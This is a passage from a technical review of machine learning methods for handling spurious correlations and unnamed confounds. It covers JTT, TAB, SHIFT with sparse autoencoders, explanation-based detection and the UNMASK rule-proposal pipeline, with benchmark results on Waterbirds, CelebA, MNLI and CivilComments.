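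One reply is that a large network can infer the hidden variable from other clues. Headlights and wet tarmac reveal rain, much as the style of a text often reveals which website it came from. This answers the objection when the clues are good enough. When they aren't, the network's inference is only a guess, and the proof in *ZIN* shows that two different guesses can fit the data equally well.

Another reply is that compression favours the real causes. Spurious patterns are shallow and differ from place to place, so as a model has to summarise more data, representing the real causes should eventually give a shorter summary. That may well be right for confounds that vary, but it doesn't help with the two digit processes in *ZIN*, whose descriptions are about equally short.

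The most persuasive reply is that text is not purely observational, because the text that models learn from includes many reports of experiments. Most people likewise know that smoking causes cancer from reading, not from running trials. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained a network to imitate an expert that first experimented on each of five variables and then used the results to maximise one of them. In the training data, variable D never affected variable E. In the test, the best way to raise E was to act on D or on a variable that affected E through D. The network ran its own experiments, discovered the link between D and E, and earned close to the maximum reward.

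So a passive learner can acquire a general method for finding causes. But the training data contained an expert's interventions, and the network still had to intervene during the test, because follow-up experiments showed that observation alone was not enough. The network was also given a list of the variables, with one input and one possible action for each.

In a second experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the rewarded object during training was always the odd one out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards did not show which property mattered. Networks that also learnt to predict explanations naming only shape, the intended feature, went on to choose by shape when the odd colour, shape and texture no longer belonged to the same object. In a similar test, a language model with 70 billion parameters could apply an experimental strategy to a property that had never been the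 relevant one in its four examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

Sceptics also point out that a model may explain correctly that correlation is not causation and still base its own outputs on a correlation. The experiments by Lampinen and colleagues partly answer this objection because they measured what the networks did, although only in very small worlds. But Lampinen and colleagues expect training through interaction to produce more robust causal strategies than passive training alone.

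Fine-tuning a confused model on the situation in which it failed after deployment may not remove the confusion, though some people expect it to. If developers fine-tune on another fixed set of recordings, the model may learn that set's spurious correlations. Training while the model acts is more promising, but it again requires failures that are visible and tolerable.

Evidence is mixed on whether changing the data helps. In a simulation in *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), more varied pre-training data reduced errors on both familiar and new distributions. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) varied the share of interventional data in artificial worlds where two variables were negatively correlated although one had a positive effect on the other. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, language models' accuracy about the direction of the effect was 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Even purely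 interventional data didn't help, so the obstacle there was probably how the models learn rather than a lack of information.

In other studies, varying the actions themselves did help. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) found that errors in recovering causal structure fell steadily as the demonstrators acted more randomly. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) compared data from near-expert and random behaviour for training *world models*, which predict the results of actions. In a simple grid of rooms, random actions from random starting points worked best, because an expert seldom tries the alternatives. Collecting data in a better way could help as much as tripling the amount of data. In a harder task, where the agent pushes an object into place, broader data again helped, but the best source depended on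 the test situations.

Random actions can break correlations that nobody has listed, as random assignment does in a medical trial. They do so only for variables that the actions affect, and few people would let a car or a surgical robot act randomly to collect data. Recordings of competent behaviour are much easier to obtain, but *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that such passive data generally do not determine the best policy, however many samples there are.

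## Experiments that hide the group labels from training

A learner that cannot act and whose data have no environment labels can use only the training examples. Several methods guess which examples break the link between the confound and the label, and give them more weight. These methods need no group labels during training, so some researchers recommend them for confounds that nobody has identified.

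### Training the model twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, propose one of the simplest of these methods, known as JTT:

1. Train an ordinary model for T epochs (passes through the training data).
2. Collect the training examples that this model gets wrong. These are the error set.
3. Add copies so that each example in the error set appears λ times.
4. Train a second model on the enlarged data.

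JTT depends on the first model using the confound. On Waterbirds, a model that classifies by background will misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, which are the images a designer would want more of. T has to be fairly small, because a large network eventually memorises every training image and leaves no errors to collect.

Liu and colleagues checked this assumption with group labels they had kept out of training. The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. The table below gives the approximate counts implied by these figures. Its last column shows what would happen if each error appeared 50 times, a number chosen here only for illustration.

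| Images | Training data | Error set | Enlarged data, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,694 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 7,721 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 3,565 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 2,457 |

The background matches the label in 95% of the original images but only 65% of the enlarged set, so the second model gains much less by relying on the background.

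More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, whose background points to the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model misses them because waterbirds are rare. Removing these images from the error set lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of its gain seems to come from balancing the two classes. Replacing each image with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy only to 86.0%, so the particular images matter little.

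JTT scored 86.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 91.4% for group DRO, which used a group label for every training image. On CelebA, where the task was to predict hair colour and gender was the confound, JTT scored 81.1%, ordinary training 47.2% and group DRO 88.9%. Averaged over these two datasets and two text datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

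### Other ways of guessing the groups

Learning from failure trains its two models side by side. A modified loss makes the first model concentrate on examples it already finds easy, which should strengthen its reliance on the confound. The second model weights each example by

first model's loss / (first model's loss + second model's loss)

Suppose the second model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 on every image. If the first model gives the correct label 0.9 on an image of a landbird on land and 0.1 on an image of a waterbird on land, the images get weights of 0.13 and 0.77 respectively. This method treats whatever is easy to learn as spurious, so it goes wrong when the intended feature is easier to learn than the spurious one.

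Another relative, CVaR DRO, has no separate first model. At each step it trains on the examples with the highest loss, up to a fixed share of the data. Liu and colleagues found that updating the set this often hurts performance. When they made JTT refresh its error set every 10 epochs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when it refreshed every 50. They leave the reason open. Once the second model relies less on the background, its mistakes may no longer be a good guide to which backgrounds mislead.

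Environment inference also assumes that the features an ordinary model relies on are spurious, which is why it failed on the digits whose intended feature was colour. Clustering methods sort the examples by similarity, so they work only if the confound separates the examples more clearly than other differences do, such as bird species or photograph quality.

### Choosing the settings

JTT requires choosing T and λ, along with the usual settings such as the learning rate. On Waterbirds it worked well with T between 40 and 60 epochs and worse outside that range. Liu and colleagues first chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They then chose them again by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy for both choices.

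| Method | Waterbirds, chosen on worst group | Waterbirds, chosen on average | CelebA, chosen on worst group | CelebA, chosen on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

All three methods, when tuned for average performance, did worse than the 72.6% and 47.2% that ordinary training scored when tuned for performance on the worst group.

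Average accuracy is a poor criterion because it favors models that rely on the confound. With λ = 1, JTT is the same as ordinary training, so ordinary training is always one of the options. In the main results on Waterbirds, ordinary training had an average accuracy of 97.3%, against 93.3% for JTT, so anyone comparing averages would pick ordinary training. JTT's improvement looks like a loss unless someone has sorted the validation images by background.

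Labelling validation images by group again requires someone to name the confound. Few labels are needed. On Waterbirds, JTT still scored 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, although it scored only 76.0% with half that number. On CelebA, 993 were enough. So labelling takes little work, but the person who marks the first image as "land background" must already have thought of backgrounds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the practitioner still has to be aware of any spurious correlations and define the groups accordingly.

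### Whether the practice has persisted

*Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that the methods it reviews for inferring groups all tune their settings on a validation set with many examples from the rare groups. Such a set reveals the confound even without group labels, because someone had to know which examples to collect.

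The habit persisted three years later. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) compare about twenty training methods in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, listing which use group labels in training, which use them only for validation, and which use none. To make the comparison fair, they select the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, even for the methods listed as using no group labels. That is reasonable for ranking methods, but the resulting numbers overstate the performance someone without group labels could expect.

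Even with this help, JTT scored only 72.0% on Waterbirds and 70.0% on CelebA in the figures that Park and colleagues reprint from an earlier benchmark. The CelebA result had a standard deviation of about 10 points across runs. JTT's original results may therefore also depend on details of the set-up.

The 2026 reproducibility study by Delzer and Bender compares five methods for correcting a model that has already learnt a confound. Four of them need group labels. Delzer and Bender consider one confound at a time, though they note that several can be active at once. They deliberately made the data scarce. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with each rare group making up 1% of the total. That leaves two validation images for a rare group, so its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. With so few images, knowing what the confound is helps little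 in choosing between models.

The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses a teacher instead of group labels. It alters each image just enough to change the model's prediction. If the teacher still assigns the altered image to its original class, the method adds the image to the training data with the original label. The teacher has to recognise the intended feature but need not name the confound. The method had the highest average group accuracy (the mean over the four groups) in six of nine tests. However, Delzer and Bender used a second model as the teacher and trained it on data in which all groups were the same size, which they could do only because they knew the confound. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, and the study does not measure how well one would do.

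### Selection without group labels

One way to do without group labels is to infer them for the validation data too. Delzer and Bender tried this with spectral relevance analysis, which maps the pixels that influenced each decision and clusters the maps. A person then judges which clusters reflect the confound.

The clusters were too poor to use in four of the nine tests, including both tests where gender was the confound. In the other five, most results were worse with inferred group labels than with true ones. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, group DRO raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 79.2% with true labels but only to 73.5% with inferred ones. On one synthetic dataset, it did better with inferred labels (64.2%) than with true ones (61.3%). Delzer and Bender attribute this to unreliable selection on so few validation images.

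Some of the usable clusters appeared only after extensive tuning. Delzer and Bender doubt that a practitioner who did not already know about the confound could have found them.

*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2024) measures how much worst-group accuracy methods lose when they have no group labels for either training or selection. Its measure, the *price of unawareness*, is the best worst-group accuracy among all tested settings divided by the worst-group accuracy of the setting with the highest average validation accuracy. A ratio of 1 means that the labels would not have helped. For JTT on Waterbirds, the ratio was 1.36, because selecting by average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 44.5%, while the best setting reached about 60%. For learning from failure on CelebA, the ratio was 1.68.

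The researchers took more care than most to keep group information out of their experiments. They did not reuse settings from earlier papers, because others might have used group labels to choose them. They also corrected for the balanced groups in the standard Waterbirds validation set, because the balancing means that even a plain average over the set contains information about the confound.

Early stopping adds to the problem. As a model learns to rely less on the background, its accuracy on the unusual images rises for a time while its accuracy on the common ones falls. Average accuracy dips, and an engineer who stops training at that point keeps the more biased model.

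Their own method, TAB, needs no settings beyond those of ordinary training. It trains a helper model and records each example's loss at every epoch. Within each class, it divides the examples into two clusters by their loss histories, then repeats examples from the smaller cluster until the two are the same size. It then trains a new model on the balanced data. TAB relies on the smaller cluster containing most of the examples that break the correlation.

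The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy when the researchers chose its settings by average validation accuracy. In the digit task, the network had to tell odd from even numbers, and colour matched the label almost perfectly.

| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.0% | 44.9% | 34.8% |
| Learning from failure | 3.0% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
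| JTT | 79.3% | 44.5% | 37.8% |
| TAB | 81.9% | 55.9% | 40.0% |
| Group DRO (group labels in training) | 57.7% | 68.5% | 85.7% |

TAB and JTT did very well on the digits and even beat group DRO. On Waterbirds, JTT was no better than ordinary training, and TAB improved on ordinary training by about half as much as group DRO did. On CelebA, TAB's improvement was about a tenth of group DRO's.

Rarity alone can't explain the weak result on CelebA, because examples that broke the correlation were about as rare there (0.84% of the training data) as in the digit task (0.93%), where TAB did best. A more likely explanation is that gender is a more complex confound than colour, which is very simple. A network has to combine hair, jaw, make-up and other cues to recognise gender, so the loss histories may separate less cleanly. If this is right, TAB will help most with simple confounds, but a confound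 that nobody anticipated may be complex.

TAB is nonetheless a counterexample to the strict claim, because nobody has to name, list or vary the confound before the model is finished. But some knowledge of confounds informed its design. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues motivate the use of loss histories with plots from Waterbirds and CelebA, where they knew which examples broke the correlation.

### What a planted confound can test

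Experimenters still have to sort the test images into groups to report worst-group accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues state that they assume the groups are known at test time, and every study of this kind must do the same. In these experiments, an "unknown" confound is one that the experimenters know but withhold from the algorithm.

CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, has no known confound, so in their test on it they could report only the accuracy on the worst species, which was 18.9% for TAB and 16.7% for ordinary training. If TAB had also removed a confound that nobody has noticed in these photographs, their measurements would not have shown it.

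The experiments also cover a narrow range of confounds. The six datasets in the comparison by Park and colleagues use backgrounds (twice), gender, colour, mentions of demographic groups, and negation words such as "never". People can see or read all of these. Four of the six are the same four that Liu and colleagues used in 2021. Researchers usually try a new method on these datasets first, and may never publish one that fails on Waterbirds. So the published methods could work better on these confounds than on others.

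The follicle images are closer to a natural case. The task is to judge a follicle's maturity from its layers of cells, but mature follicles also tend to be larger, and models learn to use size. Although Delzer and Bender did not create or strengthen this correlation, it is in the study because somebody noticed it and could measure it.

A random sample of confounds that designers overlooked would make a better test, but nobody has one. People can only include confounds that someone has discovered, and those are probably easier to notice than the rest.

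### Several confounds at once

JTT's first model makes errors where the rule it has learnt fails. Suppose that in 1,000 images the background matches the label 950 times and a watermark matches it 900 times, and that the two are independent given the label. If the first model uses only the background, its error set contains the 50 images where the background doesn't match. Including each of these 19 times makes the background useless for predicting the label, because it now matches on half of the 1,900 images. But the watermark still matches on 90% of them, so the second model can use that instead. Validation groups based on background would not reveal it if it did.

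The earlier experiment with style and colour showed the same pattern for methods that use group labels. Experiments on methods that infer the groups rarely include a comparable test.

The nearest is CivilComments, a dataset of online comments where the task is to detect toxic language. Mentions of eight identities, such as "female", "Black" or "Muslim", correlate with toxicity. Liu and colleagues scored each method on sixteen overlapping groups, with one group of toxic comments and one of non-toxic comments for each identity mentioned. JTT raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.4% to 69.3%. Group DRO reached 69.9%, using only a label for whether a comment mentioned any of the eight identities.

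The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about several separate confounds. Liu and colleagues report that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO, so JTT's gain may have little to do with the identities. The eight confounds are also similar, which is presumably why a single label could represent them all. The researchers had also listed all eight before choosing JTT's settings.

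Delzer and Bender expect methods that balance labelled groups to do worse with several confounds, because the data would split into ever smaller groups. They think their teacher-based method could in theory correct several at once, since it can alter a different feature in each new version of an image, but they did not test this.

### How the methods can work despite the proofs

Lin and colleagues proved that pooled data cannot in general identify the intended feature, yet JTT and TAB sometimes find it. This is possible partly because ordinary training usually learns the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and measured a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they showed it birds on a plain grey background, this rose to 93.7%, almost as high as the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The first network could recognise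 the birds but gave too much weight to the scenery.

They found the same with images that had a simple digit in the top half and a harder object, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. Even when the digit matched the label in every training image and the network got the rare combinations completely wrong, a simple classifier fitted to its internal features on group-balanced data could recover the object accurately. Their remedy for spurious correlations likewise retrains only the last layer of the network on a small balanced set.

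The training data therefore don't determine which of two learnt features to use, and the proofs show that this question can't be answered without an assumption. The labels in Waterbirds, for example, could have come from someone who was labelling the images by background and made mistakes on 240 of the 4,795, with every mistake happening to match the type of bird. JTT would then collect about half of those mistakes and repeat them many times, which is the opposite of what the designer would want.

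The second reading is far-fetched for birds, but we reject it because we know how such datasets are made. JTT has no access to that knowledge. It succeeds on Waterbirds because the first model happens to rely on the background, the feature the designers consider spurious.

The same coincidence explains why environment inference works on coloured digits when shape is the intended feature. When Park and colleagues tried it there, the inferred groups matched the true ones more than 95% of the time. Combined with their own training method, it reached 72.6% accuracy on the test data, close to the 75% possible from shape alone.

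Choosing between two features requires very little information. That may be why 119 validation images with group labels made such a difference to JTT, even though it had already been trained on 4,795 images without them.

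## Experiments that search a trained model for an unnamed confound

Nobody has to supply those few group labels before training. If people could examine a trained model and find the confound it relies on, they could name it then and label some examples or remove the feature. Researchers have looked for confounds in a model's explanations, its internal activations, its responses to edited inputs, and the way fine-tuning changes its weights.

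### Explanations for people who don't know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. They wanted to know whether the usual explanation methods would alert her.

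The researchers trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, arthritis from knee X-rays, and breed from photographs of dogs. They added a text tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on this artefact, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They classed a network as spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the artefact's class, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for every combination of artefact and class.

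They tested three types of explanation:

- *Feature attribution* produces a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the output. They used four such methods.
- *Concept activation* measures how strongly an output depends on a concept, such as the wrist, for which the user has collected example images.
- *Training point ranking* lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

They measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal map that marks only the artefact. By their rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The ranges below cover the four heatmap methods on images that all contain the artefact.

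| Network | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Clean, shown the same tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Relies on the blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |

When a network relied on the tag, its heatmap for a tagged image usually highlighted the tag. But heatmaps from clean networks highlighted it too. On the dog photographs, the simplest method gave a similarity of 0.76 for clean networks and 0.71 for spurious ones, so a highlighted tag was no evidence that the network used it.

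The heatmaps largely failed for blur, even when the image contained it. How badly they failed is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives much higher values, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what seems to be the same measurement on hand X-rays. Concept activation also performed poorly on blur, though, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

Concept activation raised fewer false alarms, but it detected the tag and the stripes only when someone tested for those artefacts. Scores for ordinary concepts, such as the parts of the hand a radiologist would inspect, did not differ significantly between spurious and clean networks. Training point ranking has a similar limitation, since the user has to start from an image with a tag and notice that the top-ranked training images also have tags. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that proposes concepts automatically by cutting images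 into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Beforehand, they told only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

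| Explanation shown | Clean, not warned | Clean, warned | Spurious, not warned | Spurious, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had been warned and also saw concept scores rejected the spurious model. People who saw heatmaps or concept scores without a warning rated it a point below the clean model, so the explanations helped them somewhat. But their median rating of 3 for the spurious model means they were undecided, and an undecided engineer may well deploy it.

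### Signs that people cannot see

An engineer who has not thought of tags may have only images without them. On such images, most of the heatmap methods gave quite different maps for spurious and clean networks, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 when the artefact was the tag. But she would have no clean network for comparison, and she might not be able to interpret the differences.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether a machine could interpret these differences. For each artefact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks to classify simple shapes. They trained another network, the detector, to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it. They used 70 networks of each kind to train the detector and the other 30 of each to test it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

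| Artefact | Heatmaps, flat shapes | Training examples, flat shapes | Heatmaps, 3D shapes | Training examples, 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in a corner | 79.9% | 88.7% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 99.6% | 86.7% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 79.5% | 98.7% | 70.3% |

Identifying a spurious network from concept-based explanations was less accurate, at 57% to 74%, but still better than guessing. Heatmaps of 3D shapes allowed at least 98% accuracy even when the image contained no artefact and belonged to an unrelated class, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would tell a person the network was spurious.

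So explanations can contain far more information about a confound than people notice. But the detector learnt to use that information from 70 networks that relied on the same artefact, and an engineer who could build those networks would already know the confound. Training a detector on networks that use stripes and testing it on networks that use noise would be closer to the problem of an engineer who doesn't know the confound. If the detector worked, she would learn that something was wrong with her network, but she would still have to find out what.

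### Splitting a classifier into readable features

A more direct approach is to look inside the model. When a language model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Individual entries in the list, or neurons, are rarely interpretable, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a much larger collection:

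x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Here x is the list of activations, each v is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and each f(x) is the strength of that feature in the current text. The term b is the same for every text, and ε(x) is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both this error and the total strength of the features, so most strengths are zero for any one text. Many of the features are interpretable, such as one that responds only to plural nouns.

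Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use these features in a method called SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming):

1. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person inspect each one and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features by setting their strength to zero.
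4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data with those features off.

The first step is to estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if a feature were switched off. The effect of this intervention is m(x | do(f = 0)) − m(x), where m is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose switching off a feature lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.6. The loss then rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the effect is about 0.4. There are too many features to switch off one by one, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients.

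The SHIFT experiment used a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses based on short professional biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The first step found 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and the words whose probability changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.

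In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender. On balanced data, a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
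| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In concept bottleneck probing, a rival method, the classifier's only input is how closely a text matches each concept on a list. The two methods that use gender labels switch off whatever contributes most to predicting gender on the balanced data. The human judges, who used no gender labels, matched the better of these two methods at predicting profession and beat it on the group with the worst results.

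This is a strong result because SHIFT separated the two signals even though the training data contained no examples that break the correlation and no environments in which it varies. SHIFT could presumably do this because the language model and its autoencoders had learnt from general text, where many women are professors.

The further training raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points, even though it used the same data, in which gender still predicted the label perfectly. With most of the gender features off, the classifier had little to use except the content of the job. But it could equally have used any confound that the judges had missed, so this step could strengthen such a confound.

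### What the judge has to know

Marks and colleagues write that SHIFT works "even without knowing what those signals are in advance". This describes the procedure correctly, since nobody has to list gender before training or label any biographies by gender, and the judge can discover it while reading the features. SHIFT is therefore another counterexample to the strict claim.

The judge still has to recognise what a feature represents by inspecting it. When Marks and colleagues tried the procedure with neurons instead of autoencoder features, they could interpret essentially none of the neurons and abandoned the comparison. Autoencoder features are easier to interpret, but they may not capture everything the model uses. The autoencoders left between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a judge cannot inspect a confound that lies in the unexplained part.

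The judge also has to know what the task should depend on. Someone who wanted to classify gender could start from the same biographies, labels and 67 features, but would switch off the features about nursing instead. Lin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can resolve this ambiguity from the data alone, and in SHIFT the judge resolves it. That was easy for professors and nurses, but some features would be harder to classify. If a feature responded to words about compassion, one judge might consider it part of a nurse's work and another a stereotype about women.

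The experiment doesn't show how well judges would do if they didn't already suspect the confound. The judges were the researchers themselves, who had chosen the biographies because they came with gender labels and had arranged the training data so that gender would be the confound. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, people did worse when nobody had told them what to look for. The task in SHIFT is easier, though, since a judge only has to decide whether one feature is relevant, not whether a whole model is reliable. A fair test would give the features to people who know the task but not the confound.

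### Larger models and automated judges

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports SHIFT's results on the biographies for Pythia-70M and two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Its SHIFT figures for Pythia are identical to the original ones, so the new evidence comes from the Gemma models. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

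| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with further training | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |

Without further training, SHIFT was much weaker on the Gemma models. The classifier's output matched the person's gender only 52% to 53% of the time, so gender seems not to have been the reason. More likely, switching off the features also disrupted information the classifier used to predict professions, and further training repaired this. With further training, SHIFT did about as well as training on balanced data, but on the largest model concept bottleneck probing did equally well.

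Yin and colleagues mainly wanted a faster way to find the important features. On Gemma-2-9B, their method took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time people spent interpreting features. Its accuracy was similar, but its users must already know the confound, because they pick out features that correlate with gender rather than marking whatever seems irrelevant to the profession, as SHIFT's users do.

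Replacing the person with a language model has had a similar effect. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of how well autoencoders separate concepts. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the five passages that activated each feature most and the five words the feature promoted most, and the model scored the feature from 0 to 4 for its relation to each concept in the prompt. They compared its judgements with their own on 60 examples and adjusted the prompt where the two differed. Agreement then reached 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

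That is only moderate agreement, even though the concepts were familiar and the prompt listed them. The judge tended to give a score of 0 to features that were related to a concept. If the method switches off every feature that looks unrelated to the profession, such mistakes remove part of the intended signal. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on concepts supplied by people can overlook important features. Their test was meant to compare autoencoders and did so reasonably well, but it gives little evidence about whether a language model would recognise a confound that nobody had mentioned.

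### Proposing rules and testing them by editing

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to look for the confound. The model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that seem unnecessary for the task. It has to write each pattern as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as "the second sentence contains *never*".

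UNMASK then runs every rule on the training data and keeps those clearly associated with a label, provided the association also appears in a separate part of the data. This shows only that a pattern could serve as a shortcut. To test whether a particular classifier uses it, UNMASK has one language model rewrite texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another check the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops enough, UNMASK classifies it as relying on the pattern.

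Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns passed the statistical stage, including heavy word overlap, which suggests that the second sentence follows, and negation, which suggests a contradiction. The editing test confirmed nine of the ten for a classifier based on BERT, but only six for one based on RoBERTa, a similar language model with stronger pre-training.

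For both classifiers, the test rejected a rule that matches sentence pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. A match multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, so anyone who looked only at the data would have ranked the rule high among suspected confounds.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the pipeline on film reviews, where the rules picked out words that express sentiment. The classifier's output barely changed when edits removed those words but kept the sentiment, so UNMASK reported no shortcuts. They consider this correct, because reviewers use such words to express their opinions. The instruction to keep the label the same specifies which feature is intended, much as the judge does in SHIFT. The editor must therefore understand the task well enough to recognize when an edit changes the label. In a check of 100 accepted edits on MNLI,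 94 had kept the correct label.

The rules can also serve as group labels. On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless comments, six of the ten rules that UNMASK found contained words for identity groups. These rules covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked, missing "male" and "female". Retraining the last layer of a BERT classifier on groups built from nine of the ten rules raised its worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work had reached 70.1% with human labels. A simpler search for single words associated with toxicity returned only insults, and using those words to build the groups gave 64.8%. But with a different training method, the simpler search did better than UNMASK, reaching 69.3% compared with 66.0%.

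UNMASK is the most complete attempt so far to automate the search, because no person named a confound at any point. But researchers have known about overlap and negation in MNLI since at least 2019, and about identity words in toxicity data for years. The training data of the language model that proposes the rules probably included descriptions of both. Finding them again shows that the pipeline works, but it doesn't show that the pipeline could find a confound nobody has described.

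The rules also limit what UNMASK can find, because topic and style are hard to express in a line of code. UNMASK would probably miss the reward model's unnoticed habit of stating each claim first and qualifying it afterwards, since a rule would have to detect claims and qualifications. Word counts and list formatting are easy to express, and length and formatting were among the main patterns Ravuru and Srivastava found when they ran the first two stages on a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers.

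### What a failed search proves

That collection of answers has six parts, and in one of them none of the 95 proposed rules survived. Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell whether this part contains no surface signal or one that their rules can't express.

The more likely a search is to detect a confound that exists, the more reassuring it is when the search finds nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model relies on an unanticipated confound, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If the search detects 90% of such confounds, finding nothing lowers the chance to 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. If it detects 20%, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%.

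Researchers can measure this detection rate for one kind of confound at a time by planting artefacts. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, the rate would have been far higher for a tag than for a blur. The rate is unknown for unanticipated confounds because nobody has a sample of them.

A negative result for one named candidate is much stronger. For three patterns associated with contradiction, UNMASK's edits changed the RoBERTa classifier's probabilities by less than three percentage points, with no significant effect in any of three training runs. Anyone who suspected those patterns can largely stop worrying about them in that classifier, at least for the kinds of text tested, but the result provides no evidence about patterns that nobody proposed.

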